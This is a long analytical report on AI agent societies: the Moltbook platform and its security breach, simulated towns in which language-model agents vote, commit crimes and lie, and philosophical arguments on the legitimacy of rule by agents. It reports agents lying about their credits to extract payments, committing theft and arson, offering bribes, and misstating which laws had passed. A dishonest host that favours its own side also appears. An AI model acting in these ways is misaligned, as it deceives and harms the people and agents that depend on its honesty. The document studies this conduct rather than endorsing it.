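On 31 January, the security firm Wiz found a key in the website's public code that gave access to its whole database. Anyone with the key could take over any agent, read private messages and rewrite any post, which Wiz proved by editing one. With Wiz's help, Moltbook fixed the security flaws in a little over three hours. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* also reports that the 1.5 million registered agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. One person could use a simple program to register as many agents as they liked. People could also post as agents, because Moltbook didn't check whether an AI had written a message.

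The ratio of 88 to 1 is based on registered agents, most of which never did anything. Only 183,565 accounts had posted or commented by the end of July. *MoltGraph* (2026) found 2,328 agents under Schlicht's X account, many of them for maintenance and testing, but only four under the account with the next most. The typical owner of an active agent therefore probably ran one or a few, and the ratio is better evidence of how easily anyone could inflate the count than of how many agents most owners ran.

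It is harder to establish how often owners told their agents what to post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that the heartbeat should make an agent left alone post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap, and classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were classed as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

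Li also traced six themes that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Another theme, the phrase "my human", came from the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

A serious weakness of the method is that an irregular rhythm shows only that an agent was not keeping to a heartbeat, not that somebody was prompting it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting at the end of their study acted at irregular intervals, but many of these were scripts that ran in bursts of several actions a minute, faster than a person could type.

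Li's check on the method is also shaky. After the breach, the site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's access key. Li reports in one passage that agents run by hand returned first, and in another that agents on a heartbeat did.

Individual cases are more convincing. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments in Li's early data, almost all on 5 February and often within seconds of each other. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people staged the post in which an agent seemed to rally others to invent a secret language. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines a chain letter that asked agents to describe daily life with their human and pass the request on. Seven coordinated accounts, probably controlled by one person, wrote most of the copies. A few other agents complied, but their posts stopped when the seven accounts stopped.

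An agent follows its owner's settings even when nobody prompts it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners specify these closely, while others leave the agent wide latitude. Either way, an unprompted post may express a view that the owner chose earlier.

### Who held power on the site

Moltbook's operator could change the behaviour of the whole population by editing a text file, because every agent on a heartbeat regularly downloaded its instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of these files and compared activity before and after each change:

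| Date in 2026 | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | 90.1% of posts get a comment | 32.0% |
| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community on their first day | 32.9 actions per new agent that day | 4.0 |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle before posts become visible; looser rules on following others | 12,176 posts a day | 31,629 |
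| About 1 March | New checklist, which tells agents not to post just because time has passed | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |

These comparisons have no control group, and other events overlapped with them, such as the flood of tokens in the week after 5 February. The effect of the limits on new agents is the clearest because it appeared in the activity those limits restricted.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work and gentle advice does not. The March result suggests that advice can work too, depending on where it is placed. "Do not post just because it's been a while" is advice, but it was on the checklist that agents worked through, while earlier advice was in a reference file. A request to upvote good posts had little effect in the reference file. After it moved to the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, a small change over only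 four days.

The operator had only limited control over the site. After it introduced the maths puzzle to keep out junk, the share of posts flagged as spam nearly doubled. Owners chose each agent's model and personality and could disconnect the agent at any time. Some traits, such as a flattering tone, persisted through every change of instructions, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute them to the models. The AI companies that trained those models therefore also shaped the site.

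The agents had the least power. They could found communities and complain about spam, but they had no vote on the rules, the shutdown or the sale to Meta. Moltbook's original terms made agents responsible for their own content and owners responsible for monitoring them. Digital Today reports that after the sale, Moltbook revised the terms to make users fully responsible for what their agents do.

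### What watching was worth

Observers could read almost everything the agents said in public, but many still misunderstood it. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines outrun human control. People who saw only the posts could not tell whether an agent was acting on its own or repeating its owner's words, or know that the count of 1.5 million agents was nearly meaningless. Wiz learned the number of owners through a security hole, and other researchers had to download millions of posts. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that even then, public traces alone could not show how far the agents' own decisions drove their behaviour.

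Observers would need to know who owns each agent, what instructions it follows and when a person has stepped in to judge a system like this. On Moltbook, anyone could read the operator's files, and many profiles named an owner's X account. But the owners' own instructions, the ones that differed from agent to agent, stayed private.

Moltbook is weaker evidence about how people fare when agents govern something those people depend on. Observers could freely stop watching, and anyone who wanted a say could register an agent. The agents' decisions did not bind people outside the site. Some outsiders chose to take a financial stake, and a cryptocurrency tied to the excitement rose by 1,800 percent. A tenant whose rent depends on bargaining between other people's agents has no such choice, even if she can read every message they exchange.

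## Simulated towns where agents make and break their own laws

Moltbook's agents had no vote on the site's rules, but researchers have built simulated towns where agents can both vote on the rules and break them. In Smallville (2023), built by a team at Stanford, language-model agents with memories and plans behaved plausibly like neighbours for a few simulated days. In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera put up to about 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft, where they took up different trades, paid taxes and spread a religion.

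*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five newer towns that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days each. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools (actions the software allows, such as walking to the library or paying a neighbour). The towns shared a map, a set of rules and a cast of characters, including Flora, a "resource strategist", and Anchor, a "conflict mediator". They differed only in the language model behind the characters.

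### How a town makes a law

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three and can earn more when the others vote to reward its work. Agents also need "influence", which they gain by publishing, by getting proposals accepted or through physical contact.

The constitution starts with five articles that the researchers wrote. Agents can change it in three steps:

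1. An agent submits a proposal at the town hall.
2. The others vote. The proposal passes once 70 percent of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a town of ten needs six more votes.
3. An administrator, a separate AI program that the residents cannot see, carries out the decision.

The same procedure can add a tool to the town, create an agent or remove one.

The software also let agents punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. The agents' instructions called violence criminal and theft illegal, but also listed punching as a way to gain influence. Victims could file complaints at the police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that, by design, complaints had no effect and nobody punished any crime.

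### Five outcomes

The crime totals below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary, and most of the voting figures come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. The rest are from the paper.

| Model in the town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% of 332 | 32 |
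| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% | 12 |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 2 | No votes cast | 0 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes in the mixed town, all punches, thefts or fires, so the company's total of 352 probably also includes threats. They also put support for proposals there near or below 55 percent, not 63 percent.

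Crime had little relation to survival in these results. The Grok and Gemini towns each had about 46 crimes a day, but all the agents died in the Grok town and none died in the Gemini town. The GPT-5-mini town also died out, with only two crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that the deaths appeared to come from lack of energy rather than from crime. Some agents ran out of energy while still holding credits that could have bought more. Theft may have made matters worse in the Grok town, but the town's collapse is weak evidence that crime destroys a society of agents.

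### A town without crime

The agents in the Claude town passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of reputation scores. No agent committed a crime or died during the run.

Almost nobody voted against anything either. Emergence AI calls this a "rubber-stamp dynamic", while Akkil and colleagues think that so many votes suggest real engagement. In the paper, the 98 percent is the share of individual votes in favour, about 325 of the 332. Gizmodo misreads it as the share of proposals that passed, and Fortune (2026) mistakenly describes all 332 votes as votes in favour. Each proposal needed six votes in favour to pass, so no more than 54 of the 58 can have passed.

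The figure may also overstate how far the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically with its sixth vote, when three agents might not yet have voted. If the same three opposed every law but always reached the town hall last, the town would still look nearly unanimous. The average proposal drew 5.7 votes, so about a third of the agents took no recorded position on it.

Much of the content of these laws came from the researchers. Flora, which proposed the tax on inactivity, had instructions to push for taxes and penalties in an economy that should "punish inaction and reward impact". Anchor proposed the rule on testable claims, but the original constitution already required evidence that others could check before any discovery was recognised. Another character, Spark, had the goal of submitting more proposals than anyone else. The characters had the same instructions in every town, so the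 choice of model must explain why the Claude town passed so many more laws than the others.

The Claude town also had the most verified lies, with 18, compared with 12 in the mixed town, 5 in the Gemini town, 4 in the Grok town and none in the GPT-5-mini town. Akkil and colleagues found them by having a language model search all 70,489 actions across the five towns for possible deception, then checking each suspicious case against payment records and other logs. In nearly all the Claude cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, although the records showed that it had credits to spend.

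The evidence that these agents lied is stronger than the evidence that they lied more than the others. An agent that told the same story to five neighbours was counted five times, and all 29 suspicious actions in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Grok town had 4 confirmed cases in about four days, nearly the same daily rate as 18 in 15 days. Claims about credits are also easier to check than other claims, and the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out 8 of the 16 suspicious cases in the Gemini town. The model that searched for lies was also a Gemini model, which may have made it miss some in that town.

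The remaining 11 suspicious actions in the Claude town were part of experiments that the agents had announced. The agents spread false claims to see how others would respond. The town's new articles on testable claims rewarded this kind of work. Akkil and colleagues left these cases out of the 18 because it is debatable whether an approved experiment breaks a rule.

None of the suspicious actions occurred before the tenth day, so a one-week trial would have shown no crime or known dishonesty in the town.

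It isn't clear whether lying was illegal. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the acts that the rules prohibited, but also classify it as conduct that breaks no explicit rule, and the instructions they reprint forbid only violence, theft and arson. More importantly, they did not measure whether the agents obeyed the 32 articles the town had passed, so its clean record means only that no agent broke the few prohibitions the researchers had written.

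### Four models in one town

In the mixed town, Claude and GPT-5-mini each ran two characters, while Grok and Gemini each ran three. Two of the Gemini characters, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count.

Crimes made up 0.4 percent of the three Grok characters' actions, compared with 4.6 percent in the town where Grok ran every character. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the three. Vaid found the opposite effect when one cheating agent led its neighbours to cheat. If Akkil and colleagues are right, testing a model on its own could make it seem either safer or more dangerous than it would be among other agents.

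However, the comparison is flawed because the two rates cover different sets of characters. Grok ran all ten characters in its own town, where the rate was 4.6 percent, but only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in the mixed town, where it was 0.4 percent. The lower rate therefore excludes Anchor, the character most likely to offend. Anchor's instructions suggest physical confrontations as a way to create conflict, and when Hyland-Wood and colleagues later filled a rebuilt town with Grok agents, Anchor committed between 86 and 90 percent of the crimes in two of their studies.

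This can't account for the whole difference. Five agents in the original Grok town had committed crimes by the end of the first day, and another character, Kade, had a rate of 3.6 percent when Grok ran it. The surrounding population probably had some effect, but how much is unknown. Comparing the same three characters in both towns would give a better estimate.

Claude agents, by contrast, committed slightly more crimes in the mixed town, all by one character, Kade, on one day. Kade had committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora set fire to Kade's home twice and to the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were the only three violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents.

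Kade's actions look more like retaliation than like a safe agent learning bad norms from its peers, which is how Emergence AI's summary interprets them. Kade acted only against the agent that had burned down its home, in a town where a complaint to the police had no effect.

The mixed town also had more open disputes about its laws. Flora announced that an article the others had rejected was in force. Another agent voted on a proposal that failed, then claimed 37 hours after the failure that it had passed. These lies could not change the official record, but they could mislead residents who relied on neighbours to tell them the law.

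Agents often tried to buy votes, especially in the Grok town, where they made about 25 offers. Only two deals in all five towns left evidence that a vote had followed. In one, agents traded votes without payment. In the other, the agent that received the credits publicly returned them. No bribe to harm a third party succeeded.

### How far one run can be trusted

Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town several times and report broadly consistent outcomes, but their figures come from one representative run per town, and they warn against using these figures to rank models. Each town had only ten agents, so one agent that repeatedly committed arson could dominate its crime figures. The researchers also used mostly cheaper models to limit costs, and the companies' strongest models might have behaved differently. Gizmodo adds that Emergence AI sells the kind of safety product it recommends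 on the basis of these results.

In repeat runs by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, three towns with the same model, characters and rules, and with no enforcement, had between 0 and 33 crimes each in three simulated days. Someone who saw only one of them could have reported a peaceful society or a violent one.

### Preventing crimes or punishing them

Emergence AI did not release the software behind its towns, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a smaller version, CoordX World, from the published instructions, constitution and logs. It had ten agents and 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. All the agents used a newer Grok model because the researchers wanted to test a worst case. They completed 79 main runs in four studies and registered their hypotheses before each study began.

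The three researchers had an interest in the outcome. Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed CoordX, the record-keeping system the studies tested, and all three designed the part that decides which actions are valid. They disclose this, report every run, and have published their code and data.

The first three studies compared preventing crimes with punishing them. Under prevention, the software blocked every criminal act before it took effect. Under punishment, the act went ahead, a victim or witness could report it, and the offender lost influence if the report was proven. In one version of punishment, the chance of proof matched how often police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes, from 6.5 percent for arson to 48.6 percent for intimidation. In the other, a shared record of every action proved every true report.

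The second study ran each arrangement five times:

| Arrangement | Crimes in five runs |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 |
| Prevention | 0, with 37 attempts refused |

Towns with prevention had zero crimes because the software blocked agents from committing them. In the first study, one of the three towns with prevention still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

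Punishment appears to have been worse than no punishment, but agents reported too few crimes to give it much chance of working. They had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and where proof was certain they reported only 11 of 260. In the third study, agents could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The five towns with certain proof had 118 crimes, compared with 154 where proof was uncertain.

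Even then, offenders could expect to gain from crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. If victims or witnesses report a third of such acts and every report is proven, the expected loss is 210 × 0.33, or about 69 points. With the lower chance of proof, it is about 34. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if agents report more than 38 percent of acts when proof is certain, or more than 78 percent at the lower chance of proof.

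A better bargain probably would not have changed the main offender, Anchor, which committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 punishments. When punished agents offended again, they typically did so within one simulated hour. Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated each report as more conflict rather than as a drawback. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

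Agents other than Anchor may have responded to the threat. They committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. But their instructions also told them which system they were under, so the warning alone could have caused the difference.

The study therefore mostly tests punishment on one character whose instructions rewarded conflict. Its result is still relevant to accountability, because fining an agent may not change its behaviour if its instructions stay the same, whereas the person who wrote the instructions can change them and may have money or a reputation to lose.

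### An honest host and a dishonest one

In those three studies, one honest program ran the town. In the fourth, Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly modelled a marketplace whose owner also trades there. They divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the town. The host decided which actions to refuse and judged every complaint.

When the host was honest, no agent committed a crime in five runs. When the researchers made it favour its own side, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents over another five runs. Agents filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none. It also made 55 false accusations against agents of the other two organisations and upheld them all, so an innocent agent was punished each time.

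The corrupt justice system did not protect even the host's own members. Anchor, which belonged to the host's organisation, committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents on its own side. Those agents filed 15 of the failed complaints.

In ten more runs, the organisations checked each other's actions and complaints, and none could decide a case against its own agents. There were no crimes or false convictions, even in the five runs where the host's organisation tried to cheat. An honest host had stopped crime just as well, so the advantage of shared checking is that no one has to know whether the host is honest.

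These totals follow largely from the design, because the researchers scripted the dishonesty. They list the crimes and false convictions as checks that the experiment worked. The open question was how the agents would react, and both of the researchers' predictions were wrong. They expected victims either to stop complaining once complaints proved useless or to strike back. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and they tried to attack the host's agents no more often than under an honest host. Nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents from the town.

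Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that agents cannot currently be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host. That may be right, but in every version these agents were falsely told that the town refused crimes and that the record would prove any crime they reported. The runs also lasted only two days, which left little time to organise. A vote to remove the host would have been hard to win, because the 70 percent rule in the original constitution requires seven votes and the two honest organisations had only six agents. They would have needed at least one vote from the host's side, perhaps from one of the agents that Anchor had attacked.

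A dishonest host can thus do damage while the town's democratic procedures remain intact. The agents could make proposals and vote throughout, but only the host could decide what had happened.

### What the votes show about self-government

The towns show that some agents can run a legislature for two weeks without a person guiding each decision. The Claude agents steadily proposed laws, voted and amended their constitution, while the GPT-5-mini agents never cast a vote, although the procedure was available to them.

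Self-government can also help a group of agents survive. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents a shared fishery. The agents wrote laws as computer code, tested them and voted on them, and the laws that passed took effect. When fish were plentiful, the community's chance of surviving with nobody starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent under this system. When there were too few fish to feed everyone, the system could not save the fishery. Agents often drafted laws that would remove members, but then voted those laws down.

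How a law was presented strongly affected these votes. The same exile law passed 8 percent of the time when a preview immediately named the agent that would have to leave, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would come only in a future crisis. Most agents could describe the removal in their own words, and giving them the full code did not close the gap, so the difference was not simply a matter of misunderstanding. People also vote differently when they can see who will suffer, but whoever designs the preview has a lot of influence over the law.

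Agents' votes about themselves were even less stable. One sentence of framing raised the share of agents that agreed to their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. This is a reason for caution about the vote in Emergence World in which Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". If one sentence in its instructions had been different, Mira might have voted the other way and justified that vote just as well.

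Large majorities among copies of one model deserve similar caution. When ten people agree on a proposal, their different experiences make the agreement evidence that it can withstand several kinds of objection. The ten Claude agents had different roles and memories, but they shared a model and any blind spots it had. Agents in the town with four models opposed proposals much more often, although they also had more to argue about.

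The agents' laws also took effect only through the administrator. After seven agents died in the mixed town, the survivors voted to create a new agent called Lux. They passed a welcome protocol, and two of them published a letter to the newcomer. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Human parliaments also depend on officials, but they can summon a minister and demand an explanation. These residents had no such power because they could not see the administrator.

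The evidence is weakest on how such a government would treat people. No people lived in the towns, paid taxes there or needed anything from them. The agents that made the laws also had to live under them, which is a favourable case for any democracy. Their votes did not express the consent of anyone outside the towns, and nobody outside could have lost a home or a job because of those votes.

Suppose agents under the same constitution ran a real town's buses and, in the spirit of the tax on inactivity, voted to cancel every route with few passengers. The records could look as good as the Claude town's, with no crimes, ten survivors and 98 percent approval. Those figures would not show that a man could no longer take the Sunday bus to visit his wife in hospital.

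## What could make rule by agents legitimate

A vote among agents, like those in the simulated towns, does little to make a decision legitimate when people depend on the outcome. *Internal legitimacy* concerns the agents that take part in a system and, through them, the owners they represent. *External legitimacy* concerns the people the system affects, whether or not they have an agent in it.

Suppose a city has far more families waiting for council flats than flats to offer, and it replaces its housing officers with a group of agents. The agents read the applications, rank the families and match them to flats. They have voted among themselves on how to settle conflicts, such as which of two medical reports to believe. Two years later, flats stand empty for nine days between tenants instead of forty, fewer families live in homes that are too small for them, and nobody has paid a bribe. Even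 if the agents' vote was flawless, it gives a woman who has spent those two years in a hostel no reason to accept the outcome, because she had no vote and no agent acting for her.

She may accept it anyway. Social scientists often call a government legitimate if its citizens believe that it is, and they study the effects of that belief. Song's *Legitimacy as Affirmation* contrasts this approach with that of philosophers, who ask whether a state has a moral right to rule. Citizens may accept a government that has no such right, or reject one that does. Families who knew nothing of the bribes may have thought the old officers fair. A court may have the right to order the city to house a man whom his neighbours detest, even if the order causes lasting resentment.

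Philosophers have tried to base the right to rule on consent, fair procedure, good results and public justification. The housing agents do well by some of these standards and badly by others.

### Consent

Consent makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong. For example, taking a neighbour's car is theft unless the neighbour has lent it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), draws three conditions for consent from cases like this. People must know what they are consenting to, others must be able to tell that they have consented, and those who consent must be able to change their minds.

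Applicants for council housing could sign a form accepting allocation by agents. Even if the form is clear and public, a family that refuses to sign loses its chance of a flat, so a signature mostly shows how badly the family needs one. One family's signature also cannot bind the other families on the list, who miss out each time the agents give a flat to someone else. If applicants use their own agents to apply, each applicant authorises their own application but not the terms on which all the applications compete.

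The old housing officers would fail the consent test too. Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most people have never consented to the government that rules them. If legitimacy required everyone's individual consent, hardly any public office would be legitimate, whether a person or software held it.

Lazar relies instead on democratic authorisation, which is collective and less direct. Residents use democratic processes to authorise some people to exercise power over them, and they can take that power back. Those people depend on the residents for their power, so the two groups remain equals. An elected council could authorise agents to allocate its flats in the same way, even though some residents voted for another party.

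The authorisation has to be public. Lazar imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 100 litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by cannot tell whether the order came from a constable. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed. Housing agents could easily be in the same position. A family told by message to leave its flat by Friday needs to know whether the sender is the city's agent and whether the council gave that agent the power to evict anyone.

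### Fair procedure

A procedure can also earn legitimacy through how it treats people, whatever it decides. According to Lazar, treating people well means that those who govern act only within a defined area and only as far as the task requires. They must follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let people see and respond to the evidence against them. There must also be a way to challenge their decisions and, in the end, to replace those who govern.

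Agents ought to be good at treating similar cases alike, since they do not get tired or favor charming applicants. The city would have to test this, because in the naming game even the order of two past failures changed what agents chose.

Consistency also spreads mistakes. A model biased against single fathers harms them across the whole city, not just those whose cases reach one biased officer. Lazar makes a related point about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The head of the company that makes it can tell the engineers which definition of fairness to use, and this can affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, no individual had such influence without going through a legislature or the courts.

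Challenging a decision is harder to arrange. Suppose the agents reject a mother's claim that damp is making her son ill because they relied on an inspection report from the wrong building. She needs to see the report, say why it is wrong and have someone correct the ranking. If a second agent hears her appeal using the same records and model, it may well repeat the error. A complaints procedure can then fail to protect anyone, as in the towns with a dishonest host.

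Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that even a perfect procedure is not enough for legitimacy, because a process could treat everyone with respect, let everyone speak and still lead to a clearly bad decision. For example, the city could give every family a respectful hearing but leave half its flats empty while the hearings went on. Danaher therefore favours a mixed view, in which legitimacy depends on both procedure and results.

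### Good results and the case for automated rule

The strongest argument for the agents is their results, which matter morally as well as economically. If flats stand empty for 31 fewer days between tenants, some families leave their hostels a month earlier. Anyone who wants to bring the officers back has to justify the longer wait to those families.

Danaher, who sees automated rule as a threat, gives a fair account of its benefits. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and their officials sometimes miss connections between separate sets of financial records. Algorithms can search those records without tiring and recommend which to audit. In some fields, they already predict better than human experts.

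The benefits may include fairness. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation protects minorities by leaving officials less room for discretion and intuition. Zarsky also suggests that some of the unease about automated decisions comes from a privileged majority that expects human officials to be biased in its favour. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because the people who turn a task into code can build their own biases into it, but he thinks careful designers could reduce those biases.

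In the housing office, for example, an agent has no relatives to favour when it allocates flats. It can reread every file each night, including the file of a man who writes poor English, cannot take a morning off work to queue and does not know any councillors. Officers with 400 files each tend to deal first with the people who telephone. An agent that looks for applicants who have stopped writing might serve those families better than any officer did.

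Some of these gains would be smaller than they look. Corruption can move from the officer who ranks families to the clerk who enters their details or the contractor who sets the weights. If the agents share the bias towards machine-written text that Laurito and colleagues found, they may favour applicants who had a chatbot write their letters. These problems are reasons to check the results, but they don't undermine the principle that results matter. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will, using the example of an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change.

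Good results do not settle who should be in charge. Estlund puts this objection plainly in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are, but he denies that this knowledge alone gives them authority over anyone else. For example, a doctor who correctly tells a stranger to stop smoking has no right to take away his cigarettes.

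Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* develops the objection against a moderate form of epistocracy, his term for rule by the wise. John Stuart Mill proposed this form, in which everyone has a vote but educated people have more than one. Estlund grants that education helps people rule wisely. He then adds a condition of *general acceptability*, under which a justification for power must withstand every reasonable objection from the people subject to it. An objection can be mistaken and still be reasonable, but a man's complaint that the arrangement doesn't make him king is not reasonable.

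Mill's proposal fails this condition because the educated may have other traits that cancel out the benefit of their education. If the people who sought an education were also more racist, for example, giving them extra votes might make decisions worse. Someone can therefore accept that education is valuable and still reasonably doubt that the educated would rule better.

The same doubt applies to the housing agents. They might beat the officers on every published measure and still have a fault that those measures miss. Perhaps they learned from twenty years of records in which officers kept certain families out of certain streets. A resident who suspects this may be wrong, but her objection is neither crazy nor malicious, so the city owes her an answer by Estlund's standard.

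Estlund's critics think his argument proves too much. Thomas Mulligan argues that such objections would rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement, since a reasonable person can doubt the competence of voters too. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that knowing best is a better ground for power than being more numerous. *Estlund on Epistocracy* finds that the argument does not block every form of rule by experts, but it also offers another reason for caution. The available options may depend on who decides, so ordinary people making a mediocre choice among good options may do better than experts choosing the best of poor ones. For instance, tenants might tell an elected council about an illegal sublet but hide it from a machine they distrust.

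Another reply starts from the harm that incompetent rulers do. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports the philosopher Jason Brennan's view that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. His argument does not require experts to have a special right to rule, because it is about who should not rule. It may be a good reason to remove officers who take bribes or lose files, but it does not show that agents should replace them, since the city could also hire better officers.

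*Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying an expert makes up for people's ignorance only if they can recognise the right expert, and that in politics they usually cannot agree on who that is. They sometimes can when the task is narrow. Residents can't read 9,000 files, but they can compare how long flats stood empty under the officers and under the agents. The agents' record is therefore a good reason to trust them to fill flats quickly, but a poor reason to trust them to govern the city, because residents disagree about what a good result would be.

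Housing involves both kinds of question. Filling a flat quickly is mostly a technical problem, but whether a pregnant teenager should come before a disabled veteran is a question of values, which agents can't settle by showing that they have reduced the number of empty flats. The most defensible arrangement is probably for the council to set the order of priority and for the agents to apply it. In practice the two tasks will overlap, because an agent that decides how much weight to give a doctor's letter is also gradually setting priorities.

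### Reasons that residents can check

Danaher's own objection concerns what people can understand. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part. The people in charge may have introduced the algorithms themselves, for good reasons. His argument has three steps:

1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in decisions and to understand how the procedures work.
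2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Relying on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. People used to shelve books with books and toys with toys, so a worker could learn where things were. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is space. This wastes less room and fills orders faster, but no worker can find anything without the software. The workers know the software's purpose but cannot follow or correct what it does. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could leave people equally unable to follow or correct public decisions.

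He considers whether a general description might be enough, such as telling taxpayers that the software picks out likely evaders. He rejects this because people subject to coercion must be able to examine the factors behind a decision, though not every detail. Even this standard is hard to meet because companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each program depends on many others.

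Danaher argues that the people who design the software may not be the real rulers, because they may not understand the system either, and that even if they were, rule by a small group of programmers would be no more legitimate, since it would be another form of rule by experts.

Lazar calls for less detailed explanations, given to more people. In his view, any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to work out whether the powerful are acting within their authority and by the proper rules. The powerful owe explanations mainly to the community as a whole, because the community authorised them. They need not explain every decision in advance, but they must be able to explain any decision on request. Where individual decisions matter little but their combined effect matters a great deal, explaining the system may be more useful than explaining each case.

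The city could meet much of this standard by publishing the order of priority, the results for different groups of applicants and the number of successful appeals. A journalist could then find, without knowing how the model works, that families with disabled children wait twice as long as the rules imply. The woman in the hostel would still need the facts of her own case, because where she lives matters greatly to her even if it hardly changes the city's averages.

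Danaher wrote about systems that search data for patterns, and many of those systems could not give reasons for their decisions. Agents built on language models can write a page of reasons for every decision, but this helps only if the reasons match what actually decided the case. The city could test this by submitting the same application twice, changing only the surname. If the ranking changes and the stated reasons do not mention the name, they are no use as a justification.

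Danaher concedes that human experts may know more than they can explain, and a housing officer's hunch about a family can be as opaque as a model's score. The difference is that the city can question the officer under oath and dismiss her.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks that Danaher oversimplifies. In Volkov's view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the duties that rulers owe the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so standards made for human rulers may not fit them.

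The first half of this reply is convincing. Nobody minds that the movement of balls in a lottery machine is too complicated to follow, because nobody has a right to a reasoned choice of lottery numbers. The second half matters less for the housing agents. Even if software cannot owe anyone an explanation, the city that installed it can, and the city keeps that duty when it hands the work to a machine.

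### What people accept

Surveys show that people's views on automated decisions depend on the decision. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 American adults, 56 percent found it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions, and 68 percent objected to personal finance scores based on many kinds of consumer data. Fifty-eight percent expected programs always to contain some human bias, while 40 percent believed that designers could avoid it.

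Other survey questions have found more support. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI system. The idea appealed to 51 percent of the European respondents and 75 percent of the Chinese, while 60 percent of the Americans opposed it. Some of the support may have been for having fewer politicians, since the question combined that proposal with giving an AI system a role in parliament.

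In an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), 572 participants read about decisions made by European Union institutions, by an automated system, or by both together. They rated the existing institutions best for participation. They rated the combined arrangement about as highly as the existing one on the quality of the process and the results, but tended to see an automated system that decided alone as illegitimate.

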